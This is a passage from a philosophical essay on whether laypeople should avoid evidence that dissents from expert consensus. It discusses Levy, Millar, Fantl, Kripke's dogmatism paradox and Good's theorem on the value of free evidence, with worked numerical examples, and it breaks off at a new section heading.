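The philosopher Neil Levy defended a similar view in a 2006 paper, *Open-Mindedness and the Duty to Gather Evidence*. He denied that people have a duty to study both sides of controversies that require special expertise, and suggested they adopt the views of experts who are also morally wise.

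Brian Weatherson (2004) had linked to a draft in *Don't be Misled*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, and Levy defended it in the comments. One of his examples was a supporter of Head Start, an American programme for young children from poor families. She is wondering whether to read *The Bell Curve*, which uses statistics to argue that the programme's benefits are small and disappear as the children grow up. Levy wrote that reading it would at best gain her nothing, and at worst would weaken her warrant (her justification) for supporting the programme. A commenter answered that he would rather find out if he was wrong. Levy told him to go ahead if he had the statistical knowledge to check the claims, or would spend months or years acquiring it. Levy thought everyone else should rely on people who had that knowledge.

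Millar objects that Levy's rule depends on what the reader already believes. A climate sceptic who followed it would avoid the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The two rules compare like this:

| Reader's present view | Avoids under Levy's 2006 rule | Avoids under Millar's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the consensus | Sceptical essays | Sceptical essays |
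| Rejects the consensus | IPCC reports | Sceptical essays |

Levy's rule makes more sense given that he wanted to protect justification, whereas Millar is mainly concerned with accuracy. A counterargument that a reader can't answer may weaken her justification for a belief whether the belief is true or false, and if she meets enough of them she may have to suspend judgment on every controversial question. But a sceptic gains little by protecting the justification for a false belief. For him, Levy's rule is an agreement filter that keeps him away from the reports most likely to correct him. Under Millar's rule he would read those reports, provided he can be persuaded to adopt it.

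A commenter on Weatherson's post also joked that, by Levy's argument, anyone who isn't an expert in the theory of knowledge shouldn't read Levy's paper. The objection is weaker against Millar's rule, which covers only scientific questions with a clear consensus, because philosophers have reached no consensus about what laypeople should read.

### Whether laypeople can judge what they read

In *Vices of the Mind*, the philosopher Quassim Cassam suggests that self-confident thinkers will trust themselves not to be taken in by misleading evidence. If that trust is justified, they don't need a filter. His main example is the Holocaust denier David Irving. Cassam advises readers who encounter Irving's claims to do some research, for instance by reading a book by the historian Richard Evans and the Wikipedia article on Irving.

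Millar replies that a layperson with this much confidence is overconfident. *Do your own research!* (Levy, 2022) gives a more interesting reply, which accepts Cassam's advice but describes it differently. Cassam's reader assumes that Evans and Wikipedia report Irving's errors accurately, and uses them to decide whom to trust, rather than searching the German federal archives for evidence himself. Levy calls this shallow research and thinks that responsible people often need to do it. Its success depends on the reliability of Evans and Wikipedia, so it doesn't show that laypeople can judge historical evidence for themselves. Similarly, a layperson who reads Koonin's essay alongside the scientists' reviews is mostly deciding whether to trust Koonin or the reviewers.

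Hard work doesn't make up for missing expertise either. Levy cites research on online groups that opposed masks and other COVID-19 measures. Their members analysed infection figures county by county and held tutorials on how to do it. Some groups banned links to outsiders' interpretations of the data because they wanted members to reach their own conclusions. These people were doing what admirers of independent thinking recommend, and probably worked harder at it than most people who accepted the official advice.

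Laypeople can still catch some mistakes. A commenter on Weatherson's post said that Bjørn Lomborg argued in *The Skeptical Environmentalist* that breast cancer could not have become more common because deaths from it had not risen. Anyone can see that better treatment might reduce deaths while cases increase. The commenter thought that people who defend false positions usually make mistakes this easy to spot. Levy answered that intelligent, educated people are worse at spotting them than they suppose, and that the errors in *The Bell Curve* mostly involve statistics that few readers know. He added that almost every long polemical book contains some bad arguments, including books whose conclusions are true. Visible blunders are therefore a reason to stop reading an author, but a layperson who finds none can conclude little about the claims she can't check.

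### Knowing that an argument is wrong without finding the flaw

In *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), Fantl argues that laypeople don't have to take an argument seriously just because they can't find the mistake in it. He defines open-mindedness towards an argument as a willingness to become less confident in your belief if, after spending time on the argument, you find every step compelling and can't find a flaw. He argues that people often know an argument is misleading, in which case they shouldn't be open-minded towards it.

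Someone who sees an algebraic trick that "proves" 1 equals 0 still knows that it doesn't, even if she can't find the faulty step. Someone who watches a magician pull a rabbit from an empty hat knows it didn't appear from nowhere. Fantl thinks the same can be true of disputed questions in science, politics and religion. It depends on whether an argument would seem flawless to the person even if it were misleading. A person who knows no advanced statistics could easily be fooled by a statistical argument for psychic powers, so her failure to find a flaw is very weak evidence that they exist. She can go on knowing that they don't, as long as her knowledge rests on something she is better able to judge.

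Amateurs have an odd advantage because their failure to find the flaw in an argument counts for less, so they can dismiss the argument and keep their knowledge. If an amateur studies statistics and still can't find the flaw in a statistical argument, her failure counts for more, and she may no longer be able to do this. Fantl accepts this result, and thinks academic authors should present their opponents' case fully because readers who are trained to evaluate an argument find it harder to dismiss.

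Philosophers disagree about whether a person can dismiss relevant evidence she can't refute and still keep her knowledge. Battaly (2018) describes three positions in *Can Closed-mindedness be an Intellectual Virtue?* Cassam holds that she loses her justification and therefore her knowledge. Fantl holds that she can sometimes keep it. Ernest Sosa thinks she keeps "animal" knowledge, roughly a true belief produced by a reliable ability, but can't have "reflective" knowledge, which also requires a good understanding of why the belief is reliable.

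In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander reaches a similar policy from experience. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's pseudohistorical *Ages in Chaos* and found it obviously correct. He then read the rebuttals, which seemed devastating, and the replies to them, which made him feel silly for having doubted Velikovsky, and he went back and forth like this for several more rounds. He stopped after reading other cranks, who each had seemingly overwhelming evidence for theories that contradicted one another. For example, Noah's Flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to accept what professors of archaeology say. If someone insists on giving him a good argument against their views, he will agree that it makes sense but won't change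 his mind.

Alexander calls this the correct Bayesian response. If false arguments in a field sound as convincing to him as true ones, then a convincing argument is no evidence, like the report from the newspaper that always finds an alarming study. If true arguments sound slightly more convincing, a convincing argument is still only weak evidence. Suppose a reader is 95% confident in the historians, and would find a rival theory's case convincing 60% of the time if the theory were true and 50% if it were false. After reading a convincing case, she should still be about 94% confident in the historians.

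Alexander limits the policy to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning elsewhere. He acknowledges that people who refuse to be argued into anything that sounds "weird" will reject true claims that sound weird where they grew up, such as the claim that astrology doesn't work. He thinks that people who never learn this helplessness are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, but that they are the only ones who can discover that something basic and widely accepted is wrong.

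Fantl and Alexander show that a layperson may be entitled to discount a persuasive article completely, but this doesn't by itself support leaving it unread. If she could always discount it, she would lose only time by reading it. Millar's filter is for people who are entitled to discount the article but will fail to. Alexander's own history is a problem for the filter, because he read the kind of book it would have kept from him and learned from it how easily he could be fooled.

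### Whether laypeople can find the consensus and trust it

Millar's rule is useful only if laypeople can tell what experts think. Some people with impressive credentials say that vaccines cause autism, and a layperson may be unable to tell that they aren't real experts. Millar replies that the layperson doesn't have to, because even if she counts them as experts, they are a tiny minority of all the scientists she recognises. The layperson can find the majority view in review articles, surveys of scientists, statements by bodies such as the US National Academy of Sciences, or popular books by scientists and science journalists.

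She might also doubt that scientists are the right people to ask. Levy argued in 2019 that people have some reason to distrust scientists who don't share their political or religious values, because such scientists may be less concerned for their welfare. Millar answers that shared values are evidence of goodwill but not of competence. A trusted pastor may be less likely to deceive her, yet no better at interpreting climate data. This seems right, but the rule can do little in practice. By Millar's own account, most people who reject a scientific consensus do so because they trust political leaders, religious leaders or activists more than scientists, so they will not choose their reading by a standard that scientists set.

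Finding the consensus can be hard even for specialists. Levy reports that Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, believed in the early 1990s that scientists were still arguing about the causes of acid rain. Partisan groups had distorted the public discussion enough to mislead her.

The consensus may also be wrong. Scientists may have copied one another's opinion, in which case a thousand of them provide no more evidence than one. Millar replies that scientists form their views at least partly independently, and that those who reject a consensus are much more likely to be mistaken than those who accept it. Levy is more cautious. He stopped calling deference to experts a reliable route to knowledge after a reviewer reminded him of the many published findings that had failed to replicate. He now calls it more reliable than a layperson's own research.

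The argument requires only that laypeople be more accurate when they accept the consensus than when they also read dissent. As an invented example, suppose the consensus is right on 95 of 100 questions, so a layperson who always accepts it is right on 95. Suppose also that reading dissent would lead her to reject a correct consensus 20% of the time and a mistaken one 60% of the time. She would then be right on 76 of the 95 questions and 3 of the other 5, or 79 in all. She is three times as likely to reject a mistaken view as a correct one, but reading still makes her less accurate because so few of the consensus views are mistaken. At these rates, reading would make her more accurate only if the consensus were right on fewer than 75 of the 100 questions.

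Levy mentions the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts' economic and political predictions were no more reliable than other people's. The scientific consensus on evolution is surely more reliable than those predictions, but the consensus in other fields may not be.

The figures also leave out what a community gains when outsiders look into expert questions. Levy describes AIDS activists who learned enough virology for researchers to listen to them, and who made medical research more inclusive. He adds that even badly motivated attacks on evolutionary theory and climate science probably helped scientists find and fill gaps. Most people who read dissenting material will contribute nothing like this, but fewer outsiders could if every layperson obeyed Millar's rule.

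### Understanding, and reading without trying to settle the question

Millar treats reading as a way to collect true statements when claiming that a layperson can get the same truths elsewhere. But people also read to understand. According to Levy, people show understanding when they can answer "why" questions and work out what would happen if things were different. Someone can know that the climate is warming without being able to say what would happen if power stations switched from coal to gas.

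A person can also understand a subject well and still hold false beliefs about it. Levy imagines a woman who studies the collapse of the World Trade Center and comes to believe in a conspiracy. She is now wrong about who was responsible, but she may be able to explain better than most people why the attackers would have chosen those flights. He also cites Dan Kahan's finding that people on the political right who think climate change is not a significant problem tend to know more about its mechanisms than people who think it is.

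Levy wants laypeople to gain understanding without giving up knowledge, and proposes that they explore a question without trying to settle it. His model is a school experiment on Hooke's law, which relates the stretch of a spring to the force on it. When a pupil's measurements don't fit the law, she concludes that she made a mistake, because she did the experiment to understand the law, not to test it. A layperson can read about vaccines in the same way. She should expect to meet arguments against the official view that she can't answer, much as someone opening a book of optical illusions expects to see things that aren't so.

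Levy calls this dogmatic engagement, but the dogmatism has limits. If a reader repeatedly tries to confirm the official view in different ways and fails, the failures can begin to count against it, especially on questions that don't need special equipment or training. Even then, she should usually consult people with more expertise and different biases before seriously doubting it. Levy can't say exactly how much weight the official view deserves, so a reader may think she is only exploring when she has begun trying to find out who is right.

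Levy's proposal conflicts with Millar's first premise. Dogmatic engagement works only if a reader can take in a false claim without believing it, and the students in Brussels were influenced by statements they had been told were false. Deciding in advance to distrust an article may therefore protect her less than Levy hopes. She could reduce the risk by reading the challenge in a source that also answers it. A scientist's book about common objections to climate science would satisfy Millar's rule, because its main claims agree with the consensus, and it would explain much of what the sceptics think. She would then depend on the scientist to present the objections fairly.

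Fantl raises a different problem for people who engage with an argument after deciding not to be moved by it. He thinks that to get anywhere in conversation, they often have to appear open to persuasion, which is a kind of deception. McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, is more optimistic. She gives the example of a friend who lost his job and was drawn into the QAnon conspiracy theory while stuck at home. One can listen to him and try to understand what attracted him without lying about one's own views or announcing them at the start. Reading an essay doesn't deceive its author, and Levy suggests that dogmatic engagement may suit texts better than people.

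### The same rule with bad authorities

A person can follow Millar's rule faithfully while trusting the wrong experts. For political reasons, Soviet scientific institutions promoted the theories of Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and the results were disastrous for farming. A Soviet layperson who avoided material that contradicted those institutions would have avoided accurate work on genetics.

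Levy admits that he has no complete answer. Laypeople rely on institutions to identify trustworthy experts, and when those institutions and the rest of society fail together, laypeople will follow unreliable experts without knowing it. He replies that a layperson's own research rarely does better than even an unreliable authority. That is true only if she is very bad at telling good arguments from bad ones. With the invented figures above, she would be right on 70 of 100 questions if she read dissent, and on 50 if she followed an authority that was right half the time.

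In a later paper, *Social Epistemic Warrant?* (2026), Levy explains how a layperson can justifiably dismiss an objection that she has never seen anyone answer. She can reason that experts would have dealt with the objection by now if it were a good one. This works only if experts reliably address objections that deserve it and change their minds when the evidence requires it, and if she would hear if they did. The last condition restricts the reasoning to large questions of public interest. She can use it to dismiss a video that denies human-caused warming, but not one that gives a new date for the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini, because experts could have changed their minds about that date without her hearing of it.

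Hrishikesh Joshi argued in 2025 that laypeople may trust experts only if experts are seen to answer objections, including poor ones. Levy replies that a layperson who can't judge an objection can't judge the answer either. But he concedes that someone who dismisses good objections to bad science may reason the same way as someone who dismisses bad objections to good science, and notice no difference. Whether the dismissal is justified depends on how reliable the experts are.

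Battaly takes a similar view of closed-mindedness, which she defines as an unwillingness or inability to engage seriously with relevant intellectual options. It is usually a vice, as in her example of Paul, who believes that criminals can never change and scrolls past any article that suggests otherwise. But she judges it by its effects, which she thinks can be good in a hostile environment, one full of falsehoods and unreliable sources. Her example is someone in Oceania, the state in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, who knows that 2 + 2 = 4. This person should refuse to consider seriously that it might be 5, because refusing will preserve her true belief and save her effort for better questions. Battaly is unsure, though, whether the belief will still count as knowledge.

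This defence applies only to people who already know the truth. A loyal citizen of Oceania who was certain that 2 + 2 = 5 could close her mind in the same way and would stay wrong. Battaly also thinks that many people in the United States can still find fairly ordinary environments, where a habit of closed-mindedness usually does more harm than good. People in such places can ignore the claim that the Earth is flat without being closed-minded, because they have good reason to think it false and it isn't a relevant option. Paul can't use that excuse, because the evidence that some prisoners change is relevant to his belief.

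## When it is rational to refuse free evidence

Battaly thinks a citizen of Oceania may refuse to reconsider whether 2 + 2 = 4, because Oceania is full of falsehoods. In a 1972 lecture in Cambridge, the American philosopher Saul Kripke gave an argument that would justify almost anyone in refusing to reconsider what they know, in any environment. If it works, knowing that a claim is true is reason enough to avoid all evidence against it, even if the evidence is free and the reader is an expert who would judge it perfectly.

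### Kripke's dogmatism paradox

Suppose a teacher knows that her car is in the school car park, because she remembers leaving it there this morning. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) quotes the steps of Kripke's argument. Applied to her, they come to this:

1. She knows that her car is in the car park.
2. If the car is there, any evidence that it isn't there is misleading, meaning that it points to a false conclusion.
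3. She can put these two facts together, so she knows that any evidence against her belief is misleading.
4. If she knows that doing something will have a bad result, and nothing else matters to her, she should resolve now not to do it.
5. Giving weight to misleading evidence has a bad result, because it costs her a true belief or leaves her with a false one.
6. So she should resolve now not to let any evidence against her belief influence her.

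She could keep this resolution by ignoring the evidence when it arrives, or by making sure it never does. Beddor, in *The Toxin and the Dogmatist*, imagines her hiring an "epistemic bodyguard" to keep it away. An information diet is an easier way to do this. A climate scientist could apply the argument to human-caused warming and conclude that she should stop reading her critics. Millar's filter exempts her because she can spot most false claims, but Kripke's argument applies to experts too.

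Philosophers call this the dogmatism paradox because each step looks sound but the conclusion looks irrational. "Misleading" evidence here means evidence that supports a false conclusion, even if nobody has lied or made a mistake. For example, if a fair coin lands heads twenty times in a row, the run is misleading evidence that the coin is biased.

Gilbert Harman published the paradox in 1973 with what became the standard answer, that new evidence can destroy the knowledge that allowed someone to ignore it. In the version of the car story in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*, the teacher's reliable colleague Doug reports that he saw a tow truck take a car just like hers. Suppose that knowing something requires at least 95% confidence and that she starts at 96%, or odds of 24 to 1. If Doug's report is ten times as likely when her car has gone as when it hasn't,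 her odds fall to 24 to 10, or about 71%. She no longer knows that the car is there, so she can't know that Doug's report is misleading and has no excuse for ignoring it.

Harman's answer covers what the teacher should do once she has heard Doug. Kripke later pointed out that he himself had been talking about "a resolution to be made in advance." At breakfast the teacher hasn't heard from Doug and still knows where her car is. Harman's answer doesn't explain why she shouldn't decide then to switch off her phone and avoid Doug. A source filter carries out this kind of decision.

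### What is wrong with resolving in advance

In *Dogmatism Repuzzled*, Sharon and Spectre deny that she knows in advance that all the contrary evidence is misleading. They use the example of a football fan who reads in The Times that Manchester United won, and who trusts The Guardian just as much. The report lets him know the result, but it doesn't seem to let him know that The Guardian is wrong if it reports a different one, because it was about a match and gave him no information about which newspaper to trust when the two conflict.

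Sharon and Spectre conclude that a person can know something, correctly deduce a consequence, and still not know the consequence. That is a serious drawback, because most philosophers think that people extend their knowledge by deduction. Simpson (2024), in *The Dogmatism Puzzle Undone*, reaches a similar result while departing less from that view. He argues that deduction extends a person's knowledge only if she has no good reason to doubt the conclusion. The football fan has such a reason, because he can think of reports that he would be in no position to dismiss.

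Simpson allows people to dismiss evidence in some cases. Someone who has studied the climate models, read the research and looked into other explanations of warming can know that an oil executive's flimsy testimony is misleading. He can dismiss it because he has a great deal of other evidence, not merely because he knows the conclusion. Millar's layperson knows little beyond what most scientists think, so would have to rely on how seldom dissenters from a consensus turn out to be right.

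Maria Lasonen-Aarnio raised a different problem in 2014, which Simpson summarises. Some evidence against a claim is too weak to destroy a person's knowledge of it. If she still knows the claim after hearing the evidence, she also still knows that the evidence is misleading, and Harman's answer gives her no reason to take it into account. Lasonen-Aarnio thinks we must either accept this dogmatism or give up the plausible principle that people may disregard evidence they know to be misleading.

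Ignoring weak evidence matters because the evidence adds up. Suppose a reader is 99% sure of a claim and meets a series of independent reports against it, each twice as likely to appear if the claim is false as if it is true. The first should lower her confidence to about 98%, the second to 96% and the third to 93%, which is below the 95% needed for knowledge. After ten she should be at about 9%. But if she dismisses each report, reasoning that she still knows the claim, she will still be 99% sure after the tenth.

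Scientists can also be tempted to discount evidence that doesn't fit. When Robert Millikan, who received the 1923 Nobel Prize, and Harvey Fletcher measured the charge of the electron with tiny charged droplets, they discounted some whose values seemed implausible. The physicist Gerald Holton read the notebooks in 1978 and was shocked by how many unfavourable results Millikan had never reported. The philosopher Rachel Fraser thinks this way of cleaning data is viciously circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to removing stray pieces from a jigsaw once the rest fit together, and a defender could make the same comparison. It works only if the remaining pieces would have fitted together whether or not the others were removed.

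Salow (2024), in *Fallibility and Dogmatism*, argues that the dogmatist's mistake lies in how she values the outcome. She reasons that looking at evidence will either leave her belief as it is or make her lose a true belief, so looking can't help and might hurt. Salow tests this reasoning on a traveller who lifts a suitcase and judges that it weighs about 15 kg. His guesses are accurate to within 3 kg, so he believes that it weighs less than 18 kg. By the dogmatist's reasoning, he shouldn't check whether it weighs more than 17.5 kg, because the only result that could change his mind would make him lose a true belief. But if the suitcase does weigh more than 17.5 kg, his guess was at least 2.5 kg out and may well have been 3 kg out, so in the one case where looking would change his mind, he has no assurance that his present belief is true.

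The same goes for a reader who fears that an article will talk her out of a belief. She should judge that loss by how probable the belief would be if there were an article that strong against it, not by how confident she is today. This relies on Salow's assumption that she will respond to the article rationally.

Kripke conceded in a later appendix that the dogmatic strategy is sometimes rational. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* goes further and argues that nothing is wrong with being dogmatic about what one really knows, provided that one cares only about having true beliefs. An airport guard who knows that a passenger is carrying nothing dangerous has no need to screen him. But a guard seldom knows this without screening, and readers are in a similar position. A firmly held false belief feels just like knowledge to the person who holds it, so people who adopt the dogmatic strategy will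 also apply it to their mistakes. Anyone choosing an information diet has to take this risk into account. The paper acknowledges it but sets it aside, because the paradox is about someone who does know.

Beddor treats ignoring evidence and avoiding it separately. To explain why nobody should plan to ignore it, he uses a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make her ill for a day. Whether she gets the money will be settled before the afternoon, so by then she will have no reason to drink the toxin. Since she knows this now, she can't rationally intend to drink it. Beddor argues that a person likewise can't rationally intend to ignore evidence, because she knows that ignoring it will be irrational once she has it.

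This doesn't cover the teacher who avoids Doug, because she never puts herself in a position where ignoring him would be irrational. To explain what is wrong with avoiding evidence, Beddor uses a theorem that the British mathematician I. J. Good published in 1967.

### Good's theorem

The expected utility of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the person choosing thinks each one is. Good proved that looking at free evidence before choosing an act never lowers a person's expected utility, and raises it if the evidence might lead her to a better choice.

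*Don't Look Now*, by Ahmed and Salow, explains the proof by comparing it to taxation. Suppose a government wants to maximize its citizens' total income and must choose one tax system for all fifty American states. If it could instead choose the best system for each state, total income couldn't be lower, because the government could still choose the same system everywhere. Looking at evidence before acting similarly lets you choose the best act for each possible observation.

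Let P(h) be the probability that h is true, P(e) the probability of observing e, and U(a, h) the value of doing a when h is true.

1. Without looking, she chooses the act with the highest total of P(h) × U(a, h), added up over every h. Call this act A.
2. P(h) is the average of P(h | e) over everything she might observe, weighted by P(e). So the expected utility of A is also an average, weighted by P(e), of what A would be worth after each observation.
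3. If she looks and observes e, she chooses the act that is best given e. She could still choose A, so the act she chooses is worth at least as much as A would be, given e.
4. This is true of every e, so the average value of looking and then choosing is at least as high as the value of A. It is higher if some observation that she might make would make another act better than A.

The proof still holds when the source is unreliable. Ahmed and Salow imagine someone deciding whether to bet on the horse Red Rum, who can hear a free tip first. Even if the tipster is hopeless, as long as she has a view about how often he is right, she can act on the tip when it is worth acting on and otherwise do what she would have done without it.

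Many readers never act on what they read, but Graham Oddie showed in 1997 that a version of the theorem also holds for accuracy. A person who reads purely for interest therefore has a reason not to skip books that might change her mind. Oddie's proof requires a measure of accuracy by which every rational person expects her own probabilities to score better than any others.

The theorem is about what a person can expect, and a particular piece of evidence may still mislead her. It also depends on several assumptions:

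- The evidence costs no money, time or opportunity.
- Looking at it doesn't change the facts that decide whether her act succeeds.
- She will learn exactly one of a set of possibilities that don't overlap, and what she learns will be true.
- She has a single definite probability for each claim.
- She will update by Bayes' theorem without forgetting anything relevant, and she knows this beforehand.
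- She will then choose the act with the highest expected utility, and she knows this too.

Reading takes time, so it nearly always breaks the first assumption. That is a reason to read less, but it applies equally to articles on both sides. When people explain why they avoid one side in particular, they usually cite how they would update their beliefs.

### A persuader and two readers

An invented example shows why it matters to update well. A reader will meet 100 claims, of which 80 are true and 20 are false, and correctly thinks that each is 80% likely to be true. A persuader writes convincing articles against 18 of the false claims (90%) and 32 of the true ones (40%).

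Suppose first that the reader knows these rates. Of the 50 claims that the persuader attacks, 32 are true, so after an attack she lowers her probability from 80% to 64%. Of the 50 that he leaves alone, 48 are true, so without an attack she raises it to 96%. Either way she still thinks the claim is more likely true than false, so she accepts all 100 and is right about 80 of them, the same 80 as if she had read nothing.

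She still gains something, because reading brings her probabilities closer to the truth on average. One common measure of error is the squared gap between her probability and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Reading reduces the average squared gap from 0.16 to about 0.13, as Oddie's result would lead her to expect.

Another reader underestimates how easy it is to write a convincing article against a true claim. She thinks that the persuader attacks only 10% of true claims, or 8 of the 80. She therefore expects him to attack 26 claims in every hundred, 8 of them true, so when she reads an attack, her confidence in the claim falls from 80% to 31% and she rejects it. She correctly rejects the 18 false claims that he attacks and accepts the 48 true claims that he doesn't, so she is right about 66 claims. She would have been right about 80 if she had read nothing.

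This reader applied Bayes' theorem correctly, and her only mistake was about the persuader. Scott Alexander made a similar mistake when he first read Velikovsky, because he didn't realise how good a case someone could make against conventional ancient history.

If r is the real proportion of true claims that the persuader attacks, she is right about 18 + 80 × (1 − r) claims, or 98 − 80r. This is more than 80 only if r is below 0.225. At 0.225, half of the claims he attacks are true, so she does equally well whether she believes or rejects them. Above that rate, she should keep her original belief when she sees an attack, and reading harms her because she abandons it instead.

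Ahmed and Salow propose a principle to replace Good's theorem that helps to explain her loss. They think the sound advice is to make your act depend on the answer to a question, whenever you can do so freely. Here the question is whether the persuader attacks a claim, and there are four ways for a reader's verdict to depend on the answer:

| Rule | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Accept every claim | 80 |
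| Accept a claim unless he attacks it | 66 |
| Accept a claim only if he attacks it | 34 |
| Reject every claim | 20 |

A reader who can choose any of these rules can't lose by reading, because one of them is to accept every claim regardless of what she reads. The reader who misjudges the persuader will, once she reads, follow the rule that makes her right about 66 claims. She would do better to accept every claim, but she will do that only if she doesn't read.

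### Exceptions for people who update perfectly

Philosophers have also found cases in which someone who reasons without mistakes should refuse free evidence. In each case, one of Good's other assumptions doesn't hold. Some of these cases resemble ordinary reading much more than others.

Das (2023), in *The Value of Biased Information*, considers evidence that may be false. A man about to enter a room is 99% sure that one of its walls is red. There is a 1% chance that the wall is white under a red light, in which case it will look red and he will have no clue that anything is wrong. Suppose that in both cases he counts "the wall is red" as part of his evidence. Then he will leave the room certain that the wall is red, even if it is white. Das calls an inquiry like this rationally biased, because the man can tell in advance which way it will shift his belief.

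This can cost him money. Suppose he must choose between a bet that pays $1 if the wall is red and a sure payment of 99.5 cents. Before looking, he values the bet at 99 cents, so he prefers the sure payment. After looking, he will value the bet at $1 and take it. Before he looks, he therefore judges that looking will lead him to the worse choice, so he should decide before he goes in. Das shows that similar cases can arise even if all of a person's evidence is true, as long as she can't always tell when one of her senses has failed to give her evidence.

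A reader who meets an invented quotation in a newspaper is in much the same position as the man in the room. If she takes "the minister said this" as her evidence, she will be equally sure of it whether or not the reporter made it up. She would avoid the problem by taking "the newspaper printed this" as her evidence, which is true either way. People may find it hard to do this consistently, since the students in Brussels often remembered statements as true after being told they were false.

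Ahmed and Salow's own counterexample involves an unmarked clock with one hand and sixty possible positions. Someone who glances at it can tell where the hand is only to within one position. If it points to 53, she learns that it points to 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so she now thinks the number is two-thirds likely to be even, though it is odd. If the hand points to an even number, she will think it two-thirds likely to be odd. Suppose she is offered two bets at 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if the number is odd and one that pays $1 if it is even. Without looking, she thinks each bet is worth 50 cents and buys neither. If she looks, she is certain to buy the losing one.

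The example works because she can't tell exactly what she has learned. If she knew that her evidence was "52, 53 or 54," she could work out that the hand must be at 53. Some philosophers reply that people can always tell what their evidence is. Even if they are wrong, the case has little bearing on reading. Readers may be unsure exactly what they learned from an article, but it would be an odd coincidence if that uncertainty led them towards the wrong answer every time.

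*Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) examines people who give extra weight to the worst outcome, an attitude the philosopher Lara Buchak has defended. This is a stronger aversion to risk than the kind Good's theorem already allows for, in which someone prefers a safe $1,000 to a gamble because a second $1,000 would mean less to her than the first.

Suppose such a person holds one of a hundred lottery tickets and can choose between a safe option and a gamble. The safe option pays $1,000 whichever ticket she holds. The gamble pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11 and $1,000 on the other 89. In one version of Buchak's theory, she weights each gain above the worst outcome by the square of her probability of getting it. The gamble is then worth 0.99² × 1,000 for the first $1,000 plus 0.1² × 1,000 for the second. That comes to about 990, which is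 less than 1,000, so she prefers the safe option.

Now someone offers to tell her for free whether her ticket is one of the first eleven. If it isn't, both options pay $1,000, so her choice makes no difference. If it is, the gamble gives her a 10 in 11 chance of $2,000, which scores about 1,653, so she will take it. Hearing the answer therefore amounts to choosing the gamble. Since she thinks the gamble is worse before hearing it, she should refuse the offer.

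Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that if this attitude to risk is rational, avoiding evidence can be reasonable even for someone who cares only about accuracy. They leave open whether to accept that conclusion or reject the attitude as irrational. Many cautious readers have a similar motive, since they care more about keeping true beliefs than about losing false ones. But the argument is about people who are certain they will update correctly, and a reader who avoids articles for fear of being fooled isn't certain of that.

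The last exception concerns people who don't have a definite probability for everything. According to Ahmed and Salow, Good himself raised this difficulty in 1974 and credited it to Isaac Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld, and Bradley and Steele (2016) discuss it in detail. Many of the decision rules proposed for such people produce counterexamples to Good's theorem, while others may preserve a weak version of it.

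The persuader can show how a counterexample arises. Suppose a reader thinks the persuader attacks between 10% and 40% of true claims, but can't be more exact. After an attack, the probability that the claim is true is between 31% and 64%. If she always chooses the option with the better worst case, she will reject the claim, because accepting it might give her only a 31% chance of being right, while rejecting it gives her at least 36%. But before reading, she can see that rejecting every claim he attacks could make her right on as few as 66 claims in 100. Accepting every claim would make her right on 80, so by her own rule she should refuse to read him.

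Her situation is the closest of these to a real reader's, because hardly anyone knows how often a skilled writer can make a good case against something true. But her refusal also depends on her habit of preparing for the worst. If she used a single best estimate of how often that happens, she would calculate that reading is harmless, though she could still be badly wrong about the persuader.

### How a reader could know that she updates badly

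Beddor thinks that avoiding evidence can be rational for someone who won't respond to it rationally. His example is a person who knows from experience that she gives too much credence to anything she reads on BuzzFeed, so she avoids the site.

Anyone who knows enough about a persuader to refuse to read him also seems to know enough to read him safely. A reader who misjudges him expects reading to make her right about 90 claims, the 18 false ones that he attacks and the 72 true ones that he doesn't, so Good's theorem seems to her to recommend reading. If someone then tells her that he really attacks 40% of true claims, she can redo her calculation, find that a claim he attacks is 64% likely to be true, and keep her beliefs.

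She doesn't need to know the exact rate either. Suppose she checks a hundred old claims that have since been settled, and finds that the persuader talked her out of 50, of which 32 were true. Even if she has no idea what was wrong with his arguments, she can decide never to change her mind because of him. If she sticks to that, she will be right about 80 claims in a hundred and can still read him for interest. She is giving his articles the weight that her experience shows they deserve, so this isn't the irrational kind of ignoring that Beddor condemns. If her records are patchy, she can use a rough estimate. So being unsure how biased she is doesn't justify refusing to read unless something also stops her from applying the correction.

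The article itself could stop her. Before reading it, she knows that most of the arguments that persuade her on this subject are wrong. Afterwards, the particular argument she has read may seem to be one of the exceptions. Harman pointed out that new evidence can destroy the knowledge that allowed someone to ignore it, and an article can undermine her knowledge of her own gullibility in the same way. If she foresees this, she is like the people described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy who limit the money they take to a bar because they expect their judgment to get worse there.

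She may also forget where a claim came from. If she read two years ago that the sea is rising slowly, and now thinks of it as a fact, she won't know there is anything to correct. Resolving firmly to be sceptical while reading won't help with this.

Not everybody has these problems. After reading enough cranks, Alexander could agree that an argument made sense without changing his mind. A reader who has learned to do that no longer needs to avoid such arguments. These problems justify a filter only if the reader has tried discounting a source and found that it influenced her anyway.

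She would also need an honest record of her mistakes, based on questions settled by something other than her own opinion. If she counts every time an opponent's argument shook one of her present beliefs as a mistake, she repeats the error of the reader who scored two newspapers by her own beliefs and cancelled the better one. The record should also cover the same kind of subject as the evidence she would refuse, because someone who is easily fooled about ancient history may be a good judge of football.

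Refusing to read the persuader can also make a reader less accurate. If he really attacked only 10% of true claims, a reader who rejected whatever he attacked would be right about 90 claims in a hundred, 10 more than if she didn't read him. If he attacked 40%, she would be right about 14 fewer than if she didn't read him. If she knows that his rate is one or the other, and that she will give in to every attack she reads, she should refuse only if she thinks the higher rate is more than about 42% likely. Without a record of how his past attacks turned out, she has little basis for that judgment.

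## How filtered evidence misleads, and the case for varied sources

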